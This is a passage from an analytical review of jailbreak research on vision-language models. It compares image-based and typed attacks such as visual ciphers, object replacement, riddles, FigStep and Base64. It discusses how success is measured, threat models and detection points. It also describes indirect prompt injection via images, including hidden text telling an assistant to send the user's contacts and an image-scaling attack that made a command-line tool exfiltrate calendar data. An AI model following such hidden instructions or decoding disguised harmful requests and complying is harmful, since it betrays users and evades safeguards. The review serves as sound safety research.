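With word replacement, the gap between text and images on Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost 30 points. That is as large as the cipher's gap on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the cipher showed no gap on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text figure is doubtful, however. The paper reports an 18.4% success rate for one attempt, but its breakdown of replies for that test lists 9.7% full answers and 33.8% partial ones, neither of which matches that rate. The paper's appendix on word replacement counts partial answers as successes. By that rule,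 the text version would have succeeded on about 43% of attempts, and the gap might disappear.

### How well the pairs match

The text and image versions of the cipher are the best-matched pair. Both encode the request word by word, provide a legend and ask for the same task. But the image version puts two things into pictures, the coded sentence and the legend with its readable words. Testing a typed legend with a pictured sentence, and then the reverse, would show which part Claude Haiku 4.5 fails to guard against. If the legend alone made the difference, the weakness would be much the same as the one FigStep exploits.

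The text and image riddles have the same content in principle, but an image generator drew the pictures and may have drawn a scene badly or left out a detail that the riddle depends on. The researchers also required pictures without written words, while the text version names everything it describes. The lower success rates are therefore good evidence that picture riddles are harder to solve, but they don't reliably show how readily a model refuses a request once it has solved the riddle.

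The text and image versions of the replacement attack are the least closely matched. A lemon tree full of carrots gives a model quite different clues from a poster with a gap in a proverb, so one text attack can't closely match both. The typed instructions for the two image attacks differ too. Judging by the percentages, word replacement was also tested on slightly fewer requests than the text version, 139 instead of 148 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

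It is also unclear whether the model needs the pictures. In one published example of word replacement, the typed question is about "rolling X1" with a Chevrolet pickup. Anyone who knows the phrase "rolling coal", which means making a diesel truck emit black smoke, could fill in the word without seeing the picture. As with CAMO's "??mon cake", sending the same text with unrelated pictures would show how often the model guesses the word from the text alone.

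Small details of an image can also have a large effect on an attack's success rate. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, kept the harmful instruction identical and varied the images in several published attacks. On the small model Gemma 3 4B, two versions of the same kind of composite picture with different padding and borders had success rates 19 percentage points apart. That result comes from one attempt per request, but the difference is larger than most of the gaps in favour of images that Azulay and colleagues report. Testing only one design for each image attack therefore can't show how much of a gap comes from using an image and how much comes from the design.

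### Evidence from inside Qwen3-VL

To look for a cause, the researchers examined the internal computations of two open models. They used a technique called the logit lens on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller relative of the Qwen models in the main tests. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and normally converts only the last layer's result into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers as well. For the vector *h* at layer *l*, the probability of word *w* is

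$$p_l(w)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_l+b)_w$$

where *W* and *b* are the weights of the model's output step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers also corrected for how common each word is.

The researchers took 20 pictures of dangerous objects, replaced the objects with harmless ones, and asked the model to describe the object in one word. With the original pictures, words such as "weapon" became more probable in the middle and later layers. With the edited pictures, words for the harmless object became more probable early on, but the dangerous words remained prominent in later layers before the harmless word recovered at the end. In the lemon case, the model would answer "carrot" after "lemon" had been a strong candidate partway through the layers. Maps of the image showed the harmless word concentrated on the object and the dangerous word on its surroundings.

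For the second analysis, the researchers subtracted Qwen3-VL-32B's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal. They then measured how closely the model's activations on new prompts aligned with that direction. The alignment was strongest for harmful text, weaker for images of harmful objects, and much weaker for replacement attacks.

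The researchers suggest from these results that a model may work out the dangerous meaning from context without triggering its refusal mechanism, perhaps because the meaning comes together too late. They call the evidence preliminary, and it has several gaps. The word probabilities come from an object-naming task, not from harmful requests, and from a model that was not among the six in the main test. No experiment changed the timing or the refusal signal to see whether the model's answers changed. The refusal signal was also low for the text version of the replacement attack, which suggests that replacing a word or object hides the harm in either form. Only the difference between plain harmful text and plain harmful images points to a gap between modalities.

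Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, intervened in ten open models, including both of these. They looked for individual neurons, single values in the network's computation, that make a model refuse. They found an average of 88 per model for text. Fixing these at their typical values for safe requests reduced refusals by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used to find the neurons. They found at most nine per model for images, and disabling them had no consistent effect. Refusal of harmful text depended on about five directions in the model's activations, while refusal of harmful images depended on at least 50.

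This supports the view that models handle harm in text and in images differently, but a more diffuse mechanism is not necessarily weaker. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.8% of typed harmful requests. It refused 97.6% when the researchers put the harmful text in an image and typed a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity, and 88.7% when they used harmful pictures without text. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2% of the typed requests, 61.7% of those shown as text in an image, and only 10.4% of the pictures. The gap in refusal rates between typed requests and images therefore depends on the model and on whether the image contains words.

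### Is there a cross-modality alignment gap?

The four attacks and six models give 24 comparisons between an image attack and its text version. The image version succeeded more often in 11 comparisons and the text version in 13. Average success rates were practically the same, with the image versions 0.1 percentage points lower. Excluding the riddles, whose images were harder to understand, the image versions averaged 6 points higher, but much of that lead comes from Claude Haiku 4.5's cipher result and the doubtful figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

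The paper describes a "systematic and broadly reproducible failure mode", but the table as a whole does not support a claim that strong. The abstract on the project page more cautiously describes the success rates of image attacks as "comparable — and sometimes substantially higher", which fits the results better but still leaves out the riddles. One clear counterexample is enough to support the narrower claim that text training does not *automatically* carry over to images, and Claude Haiku 4.5's handling of the cipher is a good candidate.

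Studies of undisguised requests also support the narrower claim. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), three open reasoning models received written safety guidance along with 100 FigStep requests, either typed or printed in an image. Switching from typed requests to images raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% on LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% on R1-OneVision, and from 2.0% to 21.0% on MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

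Hiding the words may not entirely explain even these gaps. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to typed requests. This clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 settings, each an open model with its reasoning on or off. Models refused more in ten of those settings and less in seven. With MiMo-VL-7B-RL, refusals of harmful requests fell by 20 to 24 points, about as much as attack success rose in the FigStep test. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as blank images, but filler text of the same length usually did not.

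Zhang and colleagues present this as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who had concluded that refusal depends mainly on the typed text. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both groups found that Qwen3-VL-8B already refused about 97% of harmful requests without an image, and that adding a blank image raised this to 98.5%. Refusals rose much more, from 50.3% to 77.6%, on harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues did not test.

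The cipher comparison lacks a blank-image control. If Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered more requests when the typed cipher came with a white square, the picture's contents would explain less of the 30-point gap. Zhang and colleagues tested only open models, so their results don't predict whether a blank image would make Claude answer more or fewer requests. Qwen3-VL-32B is the only model from the cipher test that they also tested with a blank image. Its refusals rose very slightly, so the presence of a picture probably doesn't explain why it refused fewer image ciphers than typed ones.

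Outside researchers can't inspect what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI used to train their models, but they can test more directly whether safety training is the cause by experimenting with open models. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compares models after further training on threat-related images, on text, or on a mixture. Training on images gave the best protection on every model, with attack success rates 4 to 7 points lower than after mixed training. The paper concludes that safety in one modality "does not transfer to another", which is too sweeping, because Qwen3-VL-32B often refused harmful text in images. But the result suggests that developers can reduce the weakness by including images in safety training, as Azulay and colleagues recommend.

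## What the reported success rates measure

Base64 combined with other tricks succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4, CAMO on 81.82% of hacking requests to GPT-4.1-nano, ArtPrompt on 52% of requests across five models, and the visual cipher on 40.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested different models on different requests, and each group defined success differently, so these figures do not show which attack is strongest.

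| Attack | What counts as a success | Judge | Attempts | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | An on-topic answer of any quality | The researchers | One | 32 selected requests |
| CipherChat | An unsafe reply | GPT-4 | One | 199 questions per topic |
| ArtPrompt | The top harm score, 5 out of 5 | GPT-4 | Several masked words and fonts | 50 from AdvBench |
| CAMO | A harm score above 5 out of 10 | GPT-4o | One | About 30 per topic from AdvBench-M |
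| Visual cipher | Full compliance in any attempt | Majority of three models | Five | 159 from HarmBench |

Suppose a model that should refuse questions about lemons replies to the cake question with "Make a batter, add some lemon and bake it until it's done." The reply would count as a success in the Base64 study because it is on topic. CipherChat's judge would probably rate it unsafe because it breaks the rule about lemons. ArtPrompt's judge would be unlikely to give such a vague recipe the top score, and the visual cipher's judges would probably label it partial compliance, which counts as a failure. CAMO's judge might or might not rate it a success. Even studies with the same judge and scale can classify the same score differently, since a 6 out of 10 from GPT-4o is a success in CAMO but a failure in PUZZLED.

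### A score for usefulness

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a benchmark that measures how much an answer would help the person asking. They did so partly because Yong, Menghini and Bach had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The published example showed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the request and read the complete answers, they found no usable information about explosives.

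The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 requests that leading models refuse when asked plainly. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, which makes it easier to tell good answers from bad ones. Older collections were compiled less carefully. AdvBench, which supplied the requests for ArtPrompt, DrAttack and PUZZLED, has 520 requests, and 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions.

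An AI judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\times\frac{s+c}{2}$$

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *s* is specificity and *c* is convincingness. The vague lemon recipe might get 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These become 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. The judge treats an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, so a model that unscrambled "lemon" as "melon" and gave a melon recipe would score zero. But the formula doesn't test whether the answer is correct. A detailed, confident recipe with ten times too much salt could still get full marks.

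To check the score, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 replies by how much each would help someone with the harmful goal, and took the median rating. The replies came from 17 jailbreaks and four models. The researchers included Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral without safety training, because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three models. The table compares several automated judges with the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

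| Judge | Average over- or underestimate | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 harm rating | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT with a small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

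Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by almost half the scale and ranked the jailbreaks in an order closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the ranking itself. An attack that confuses a model scores well by this measure because it produces few refusals, even though it also produces few useful answers. By the same measure, Base64 might have had a success rate as high as 94% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read it, instead of the 3% that Wei and colleagues recorded. OpenAI's moderation tool had a fairly small average error only because so many replies were harmless. On replies that people rated above zero, its average error was 0.761.

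StrongREJECT closely matches the human ratings partly because the raters' instructions, like StrongREJECT, emphasised usefulness. Raters were instructed, for example, to decode Base64 replies and heavily penalise any that turned out to be gibberish. A judge designed to detect offensive language could disagree with these raters and still detect such language well.

### The same attack under different judges

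Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests, and judged the results in three ways. The first counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. In the third, Qwen3-30B scores each answer using StrongREJECT's instructions, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

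One of the attacks translates requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the answers back into English. Like encoding, translation into languages with little training text relies on a form of input that safety training may not cover. With four languages to try for each request, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the refusal-phrase method, 94 (62.7%) by the classifier and 4 (2.7%) by the StrongREJECT method. It ranked first among the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the third.

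The researchers read the 50 answers that their selection software had picked for one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In the lemon cake example, the model would receive the question in Zulu and reply "How do I bake a lemon cake?", which is neither a refusal nor a recipe.

No fixed formula converts one judge's rates into another's. DeepInception, the attack that uses nested stories, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT method. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the right standard depends on the harm. Instructions must be reasonably accurate to help anyone, but a harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it.

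Nguyen and colleagues did not systematically check Qwen3-30B's judgements against human ones, and some of the attacks used the same model to write or select prompts. Stronger models would probably answer more questions in Zulu. Still, the Vicuna answers give a clear reason for much of the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%.

### One attempt or several

Success rates also depend on how often the attacker may try. If every attempt at a request has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

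$$1-(1-p)^K$$

because all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. After 90 attempts, its chance of having worked at least once is about 60%, although each attempt is as weak as before.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded on 15.1% of requests with one attempt. Five independent attempts should then give 1 − 0.849⁵, or about 56%, which is 89 of the 159 requests. Azulay and colleagues observed 40.9%, or 65 requests. The same shortfall appears on all six models:

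| Model | One attempt | Predicted for five | Observed for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.1% | 56% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6% | nearly 100% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 18% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.9% | 99% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.3% | 99% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | 35% | 14.5% |

The prediction is too high because it treats every request as equally difficult. At the other extreme, an attack might always work on 15.1% of the requests and never on the rest, so the rate would stay at 15.1% after four more attempts. The observed 40.9% lies between these cases. For example, an attack would succeed on about that share of requests if it had no chance on about half of them and a 31% chance per attempt on the other half. The real pattern is probably less tidy, but the cipher worked much more often on some topics, such as cybercrime, than on others.

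Chance could explain part of the gap on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the 15.1% comes from only 24 successes, and a true rate of 10% would lead to about 41% after five attempts. But the model answered fully in 13.5% of all attempts, a figure based on many more replies, and at that rate, the expected figure after five attempts is 52%. Each attempt also used different symbols and a different order in the legend, yet most requests failed all five times.

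A best-of-five success rate can't be calculated from a single-attempt rate, or the reverse, without results for each request. For some attacks, retrying makes no difference. FigStep succeeded on 10.1% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash after one attempt and still 10.1% after five. If the attempts were independent, the rate after five would be about 41%.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent, about 5% of requests that fail every time will be counted as successes after five attempts, and 39.5% after 50. This matters most for low rates such as GPT-5.2's 8.2%, although Azulay and colleagues' majority vote should make such errors rarer.

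A fair comparison gives the plain request as many attempts as the disguised one. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests on Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. When each request was sent once, none succeeded under any of the three scoring methods. When each was sent 100 times, all 50 succeeded under the refusal-phrase method and half under StrongREJECT. An informal reading of the answers put the figure at about 42%. In any study that allows many attempts, some of the success may therefore come from repetition rather than the disguise.

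Changing the number of answers allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 answers, while DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both were limited to five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the lower limit on answers may not explain its whole decline.

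### Answers that get worse

An attack can get past a model's safety training and still produce a poor answer. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, especially those that use unusual encodings. A low score on a harmful request can't show this, because the model may be withholding a better answer. So they ran two experiments in which the model had no reason to refuse, using 37 jailbreaks that included several forms of Base64, ROT13, text without vowels and split words.

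"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two experiments on how jailbreaks affect the quality of a model's answers. In the first, 313 harmful requests were disguised with each jailbreak and sent to Dolphin, a model that answers such requests even without one. In the second, 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were disguised in the same ways and sent to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

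The apparent trade-off between a model's willingness to answer and its ability may be partly an artefact of how refusals were counted. The researchers searched for refusal phrases, a method that had matched human ratings poorly. A code that a model can't follow would therefore make it appear more willing while also lowering its test score. The lower scores are still evidence that some jailbreaks make answers worse.

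Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided AI judges by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. For example, if a jailbreak gets a model that refuses to discuss lemons to add two lemons to three, anyone can check whether it answers five. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on its existing safety training and reworded school mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs. They also wrote versions about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, to check that strange wording alone didn't cause mistakes.

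They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}$$

Here *A*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *A_J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from the success of the attack.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, in which one model rewrites prompts for another, reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, which would leave about 8% of its answers correct. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to more than 99% of the questions, while accuracy fell by up to 26%.

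Souly and colleagues, by contrast, name PAIR as one of the few effective jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible because rewording a mathematics problem can change its answer, while a general request for instructions may keep its meaning when reworded. StrongREJECT's judge can also give a high score to a convincing but wrong answer.

Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers. Their closest attack, translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%.

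Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on ciphers in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, though from a different kind of attack. They fine-tuned models on a small number of harmful examples that contained a jailbreak, which made the models more susceptible to it. Attacks that used ciphers or low-resource languages often had much lower StrongREJECT scores than their refusal rates suggested.

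After three passes through the training data, for example, GPT-4 refused 52.9% of requests when the attack asked for answers in a Caesar cipher and 52.1% with Skeleton, which presents the request in plain English as safety research. Yet the average scores were 0.20 for the cipher and 0.36 for Skeleton. Since refusals score zero, the answers GPT-4 did give averaged about 0.42 in cipher and 0.75 in English. After five passes, GPT-4 refused fewer requests with the cipher than with Skeleton (40.4% against 48.1%), but the cipher still scored lower, at 0.24 against 0.39.

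The requests were in English and only the answers were in cipher, so the loss of quality came from GPT-4 writing the cipher rather than reading it. Some answers may have been garbled. Murphy and colleagues left the Caesar cipher out of a separate test of general knowledge because models did not shift the letters consistently. The researchers expect such attacks to become more dangerous as models get better at using ciphers.

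### Does better decoding remove the penalty?

Experiments on Claude models largely support that expectation. Zhu and colleagues found that their jailbreaks reduced accuracy far less in the more capable Claude models than in the less capable ones. They also examined transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. How well a model decoded the question correlated with its accuracy at 0.79, and Claude Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

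Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The results probably differ because the studies used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues' software encodes a question or places it in a fixed template, which preserves all the information for a capable model to recover. PAIR and machine translation rewrite the question, and even a capable model can't recover any details lost in the rewriting.

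Even for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, the loss of accuracy depended on the task. Accuracy fell only from 89.9% to 87.8% on questions that mostly require recall, but from 97.0% to 73.2% on long problems about DNA cloning. Across all the models, jailbreaks that added more tokens to the input tended to reduce accuracy more, while the perplexity of the input had no clear effect, so the length of a code may matter more than how unusual it is.

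Zhu and colleagues also tried nine jailbreaks on longer biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 that had not been trained to refuse. The model had to search for information and delegate work to copies of itself. The jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. ROT13 lowered it by only 1.7%, but Morse code lowered it by 60.7%, even though the more capable models handled Morse code easily in single questions.

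The researchers call these results preliminary because the model kept switching to plain English. Even with Base64, the code it kept to best, about a quarter of its turns were not in code. They also cite evidence that models can translate a cipher accurately but reason poorly when they must write their reasoning in it. Better decoding may therefore remove most of the penalty for a single question, but not for a long task carried out in code.

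## How images change the threat model

Every success rate depends on assumptions about the attacker. The 40.9% for the visual cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, applies to someone who can produce the pictures and try five times. Security researchers set out such assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and skill, and how many times they can try. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

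The table compares the seven main attacks in order of publication.

| Attack | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Skill and tools | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Scams, hate speech and similar text, often for profit | Text, through a developer's account | None of the model or its filters | Templates, no special expertise | Fewer than ten to write each prompt |
| Base64 | An on-topic answer to a refused request | Text, in a chat | None of the weights or training data | A free converter | One, though the attacker may adapt |
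| CipherChat | An unsafe reply | Text, including the system prompt | Which ciphers the model can use | A cipher program and three unsafe examples | One |
| FigStep | An answer that the usage policy forbids | Text and one image | None of the model's internals | Software that prints text as an image | Five |
| ArtPrompt | The most harmful kind of answer | Text | Which fonts models read well | An ASCII art generator | One batch of prompts |
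| CAMO | A harmful answer | Text and one image | None of the model's internals | A word list and puzzle software | One in the main tests |
| Azulay and colleagues' four attacks | A clear, useful answer to a harmful request | Text and several images | None of the model's internals | Image generation and editing | Five, or more for riddles |

In all seven cases the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the model should refuse. Kang and colleagues considered scammers, and estimated in 2023 that a model could write a complete email for between $0.0064 and $0.016, while a person might cost $0.10. Gong and colleagues also include a user who means no harm but presses the model for advice on an important decision and may be misled by the answer, so their test set has questions about law, money and health as well as crime.

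Adding an image doesn't require more access, since anyone who can use a vision-language model can upload a picture. Of the seven attacks, CipherChat needs the most access, and it uses only text. All seven are what Wang and colleagues call non-parametric attacks, which treat the model as a black box. Jailbreak in Pieces and the last stage of HADES also use images but need some of a model's weights, so we can't infer much about an attacker's access from the use of an image.

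Images can require more preparation. FigStep needs only printed text, but Azulay and colleagues' word-replacement attack had to cover 308 sensitive terms, and they aimed for 924 starting images. Software did most of the collecting and editing, and an attacker with a single request would need only a few pictures.

The number of attempts matters in practice because a company can ban users who keep sending suspicious requests. In a test on 50 questions, FigStep succeeded on 82% with LLaVA-1.5 at the first attempt and 94% after ten. On the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4, the rate rose from about 60% to 98%, so retrying helped much more there. The riddles allow even more attempts, because a request with four hidden concepts and up to three riddles for each can have up to 81 combinations.

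### Where the hidden word is

Unlike the attacker, whoever checks a message must recover the hidden word without knowing what it is. The difficulty depends mainly on where the word can be found.

Any standard Base64 decoder will turn "bGVtb24=" back into "lemon". The string "xqvah" comes from an invented cipher, so a checker can decode it only by finding the key in the conversation.

ASCII art has no decoding key, so a checker has to recognize each letter from the arrangement of asterisks, and the attacker can always change the font. A screenshot of the printed word "lemon" is much easier to check, because ordinary OCR software reads it at once.

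With CAMO, a checker needs both "??mon" from the typed text and the missing letters from the image, unless they can guess the word.

An analogy riddle does not contain the hidden word. If its last row shows lemonade and a question mark, the solver cannot find "lemon" by decoding or rearranging the contents and must know what lemonade is made from. The answer is also less certain than a decoded string, since "citrus fruit" would fit too.

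This order doesn't follow the line between text and images. Each kind of hiding place has a typed version and a pictured one:

| Where the word is | Typed version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in a standard form | "bGVtb24=" | A screenshot of "lemon" |
| In a code, with the key supplied | "xqvah" and a list of letter swaps | A row of symbols and a legend |
| In the arrangement of marks | "lemon" drawn in asterisks | A screenshot of the drawing |
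| In pieces | "lem" and "on" | "le", "mo" and "n" in three images |
| Nowhere | A riddle in words | The same riddle in pictures |

CAMO belongs in the fourth row, with some pieces in each column. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* likewise treats FigStep's three-image version as a visual form of payload splitting.

Moving down the table usually makes the word harder to recover than moving across it does. A simple OCR program can read the screenshot in the first row, but even the typed riddle in the last row needs a model that can reason about drinks. The second row is less clear because the visual cipher's legend prints its words in plain English. OCR would find "lemon" there, but the request might not be about lemons, because the legend also includes decoy symbols for words that the request doesn't use.

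A jailbreak can work better even when its harmful words are easier to recover. Gong and colleagues compared FigStep with CipherChat on 150 questions, and on the same questions they tested an attack that puts only the key word in an image. That attack succeeded on 18% to 30% of the questions, depending on the topic, compared with 38% to 86% for FigStep, which prints the entire request where OCR can read it.

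### What an image adds

If images need no special access and every hiding place has a typed version, it is fair to ask what they give an attacker.

One advantage for an attacker is that an image adds a second channel to the same message. The typed text can be a harmless instruction, such as a request to fill in a list, while the image contains the harmful subject. In CAMO, Jiang and colleagues split the sensitive word itself between the text and the image. An attacker can do something similar with text alone by spreading fragments over several documents, but an image makes it possible in one short message.

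Images also offer many more ways to express one idea. The word "lemon" has one correct spelling and few synonyms, but a picture can show a whole lemon, a slice on a glass, a cartoon, or a tree with carrots in place of its fruit. Azulay and colleagues used up to three pictures for each hidden concept in a single request, so that the others might help if one was unclear. The visual cipher's software can also assign new symbols for every attempt. A list of forbidden pictures would therefore be even less useful than a list of forbidden words.

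The attack's weakness is that it depends on how accurately the model perceives images. A typed code reaches the model exactly as written, even if the model can't decode it, but a picture may be badly drawn, or the vision encoder may miss a detail that matters. In early trials, Azulay and colleagues found that models often described the pictures literally or went off topic. Telling the model to interpret the images before doing anything else reduced the problem, but misunderstandings remained common.

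### Will better vision help the attacker?

Azulay and colleagues suggest that image attacks may become "more potent" as models improve. In the formula used for ASCII art, better vision raises *q*, the chance that the model recovers the hidden meaning. The effect on attacks therefore depends on *r*, the chance that the model then refuses.

Their results for the two image replacement attacks, which replace the sensitive object with a harmless one or a placeholder, show how much this can vary. The last column below uses the same rough calculation as for the visual cipher, which assumes that the model understands every image and that its other replies keep their present proportions. Each range covers the two attacks.

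| Model | Misunderstood | Refused | Full answers | Full answers if nothing were misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46–63% | 2–13% | 31–33% | 61–83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13–20% | 72–83% | 3–6% | 4–7% |

On these figures, perfect vision would roughly double, or more than double, the rate of full answers from Qwen3-VL-32B and barely change the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5. As with the cipher, the true rates could be lower if a model that reads images better also recognises more harmful requests.

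Comparing models doesn't settle the matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the visual cipher far better than Gemini 3 Flash did, but it resisted the typed cipher equally well, which suggests that it is more ready to refuse ciphers in general rather than better at reading images. The fine-tuning experiment with ArtPrompt doesn't settle it either, because much better reading changed the attack's success rate only slightly.

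Wei and colleagues warn that mismatched generalization could grow with scale, which is a reason for pessimism. Each time a model's vision improves, attackers could use pictures that were previously too hard for it, and safety training on today's picture puzzles might not cover them.

Better vision may also not help against drawings that arrive as typed text. Jiang and colleagues, who designed ArtPrompt, expected it to work on models that accept images, because the model still receives the drawing as a string of characters rather than as a picture.

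Better vision will most likely strengthen image attacks on models that seldom refuse harmful requests they can read, and matter much less for models that usually refuse them. A direct test would be to improve a model's vision without changing its safety training, then repeat the same attacks.

### When someone else supplies the image

In all seven attacks, the user prepares the message and knows what it hides. An image can also come from a third party, such as a website owner or email sender, and contain instructions that the user can't see. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) calls the first kind a direct attack and the second an indirect one, in which the attacker changes a source that the model will read. The OECD, summarising NIST's classification, also lists indirect prompt injection separately from misuse.

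Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lemon cake. The page has a photograph of a lemon with text on its skin in nearly the same yellow, telling the assistant to send the user's contacts to the page's owner. The assistant may read and follow this instruction even though the user sees only a lemon.

Here the user is the victim, and nearly every part of the threat model changes:

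| | The user attacks the model | A third party attacks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer the model should refuse | An action that harms or misleads the user |
| Access | An account with the AI service | A place where the assistant will find the image |
| Attempts | Can read each reply and try again | Often can't see the reply, but one image may reach many users |
| Who must not notice | The model's safeguards | The user, and any safeguards |

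FigStep can use large black letters on a white background because the person who uploads the image already knows what it contains. A third-party attacker has to make the text readable to the model but invisible to a person.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also less useful against a third party. "Send my contacts to this address" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user. The model has to work out who is giving the instruction, but *Gandalf the Red* points out that language models don't strictly separate a developer's commands from other text they receive. Gong and colleagues describe a "power struggle" between the typed text and the text in the image in prompt injection, whereas in FigStep the two work together.

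In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a third-party attack in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Many AI services shrink large images before passing them to the model. The researchers made pictures that looked ordinary at full size but showed written instructions when shrunk. They used one such picture to make Google's publicly available Gemini command-line tool send calendar data to an outside address. The tool didn't show the user the shrunken picture, and its settings in the test let it act without asking for approval.

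Third parties can also do this without images. In *Agentic AI Security*, for example, a job applicant scatters instructions through a résumé. Harmful image files aren't new. Kang and colleagues cite an attack on iPhones, described in 2021, that used an image file to run a hidden program on the phone. It worked because the code that opened the image lacked a check, which programmers could add. The calendar attack involved no such bug to fix, because the model correctly read the instructions in the picture and followed them.

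## What can be detected, and where

In the calendar attack, the user saw an ordinary full-size picture, but the model received a smaller copy that contained instructions. A filter that checked only the full-size picture would probably have found nothing. Operators of AI services can run checks at several points between the question and the answer, and they have different material to examine at each point.

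The table follows four ways of hiding "lemon" through six kinds of check. It assumes that a filter always recognises the plain word.

| Check | "bGVtb24=" | Screenshot of "lemon" | "??mon" with letters in an image | Riddle in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list on typed text | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Decoder, then filter | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
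| OCR, then filter | Misses it | Finds it | Recovers loose letters | Misses it |
| Description of the image, then filter | Misses it | Finds it | Must solve the sums | Must solve the riddle |
| Classifier for text and image together | Must decode it | Finds it | Must solve the sums | Must solve the riddle |
| Output classifier | Finds it in the recipe | Finds it in the recipe | Finds it in the recipe | Finds it in the recipe |

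The last row holds only if the model answers in plain English.

### Typed text

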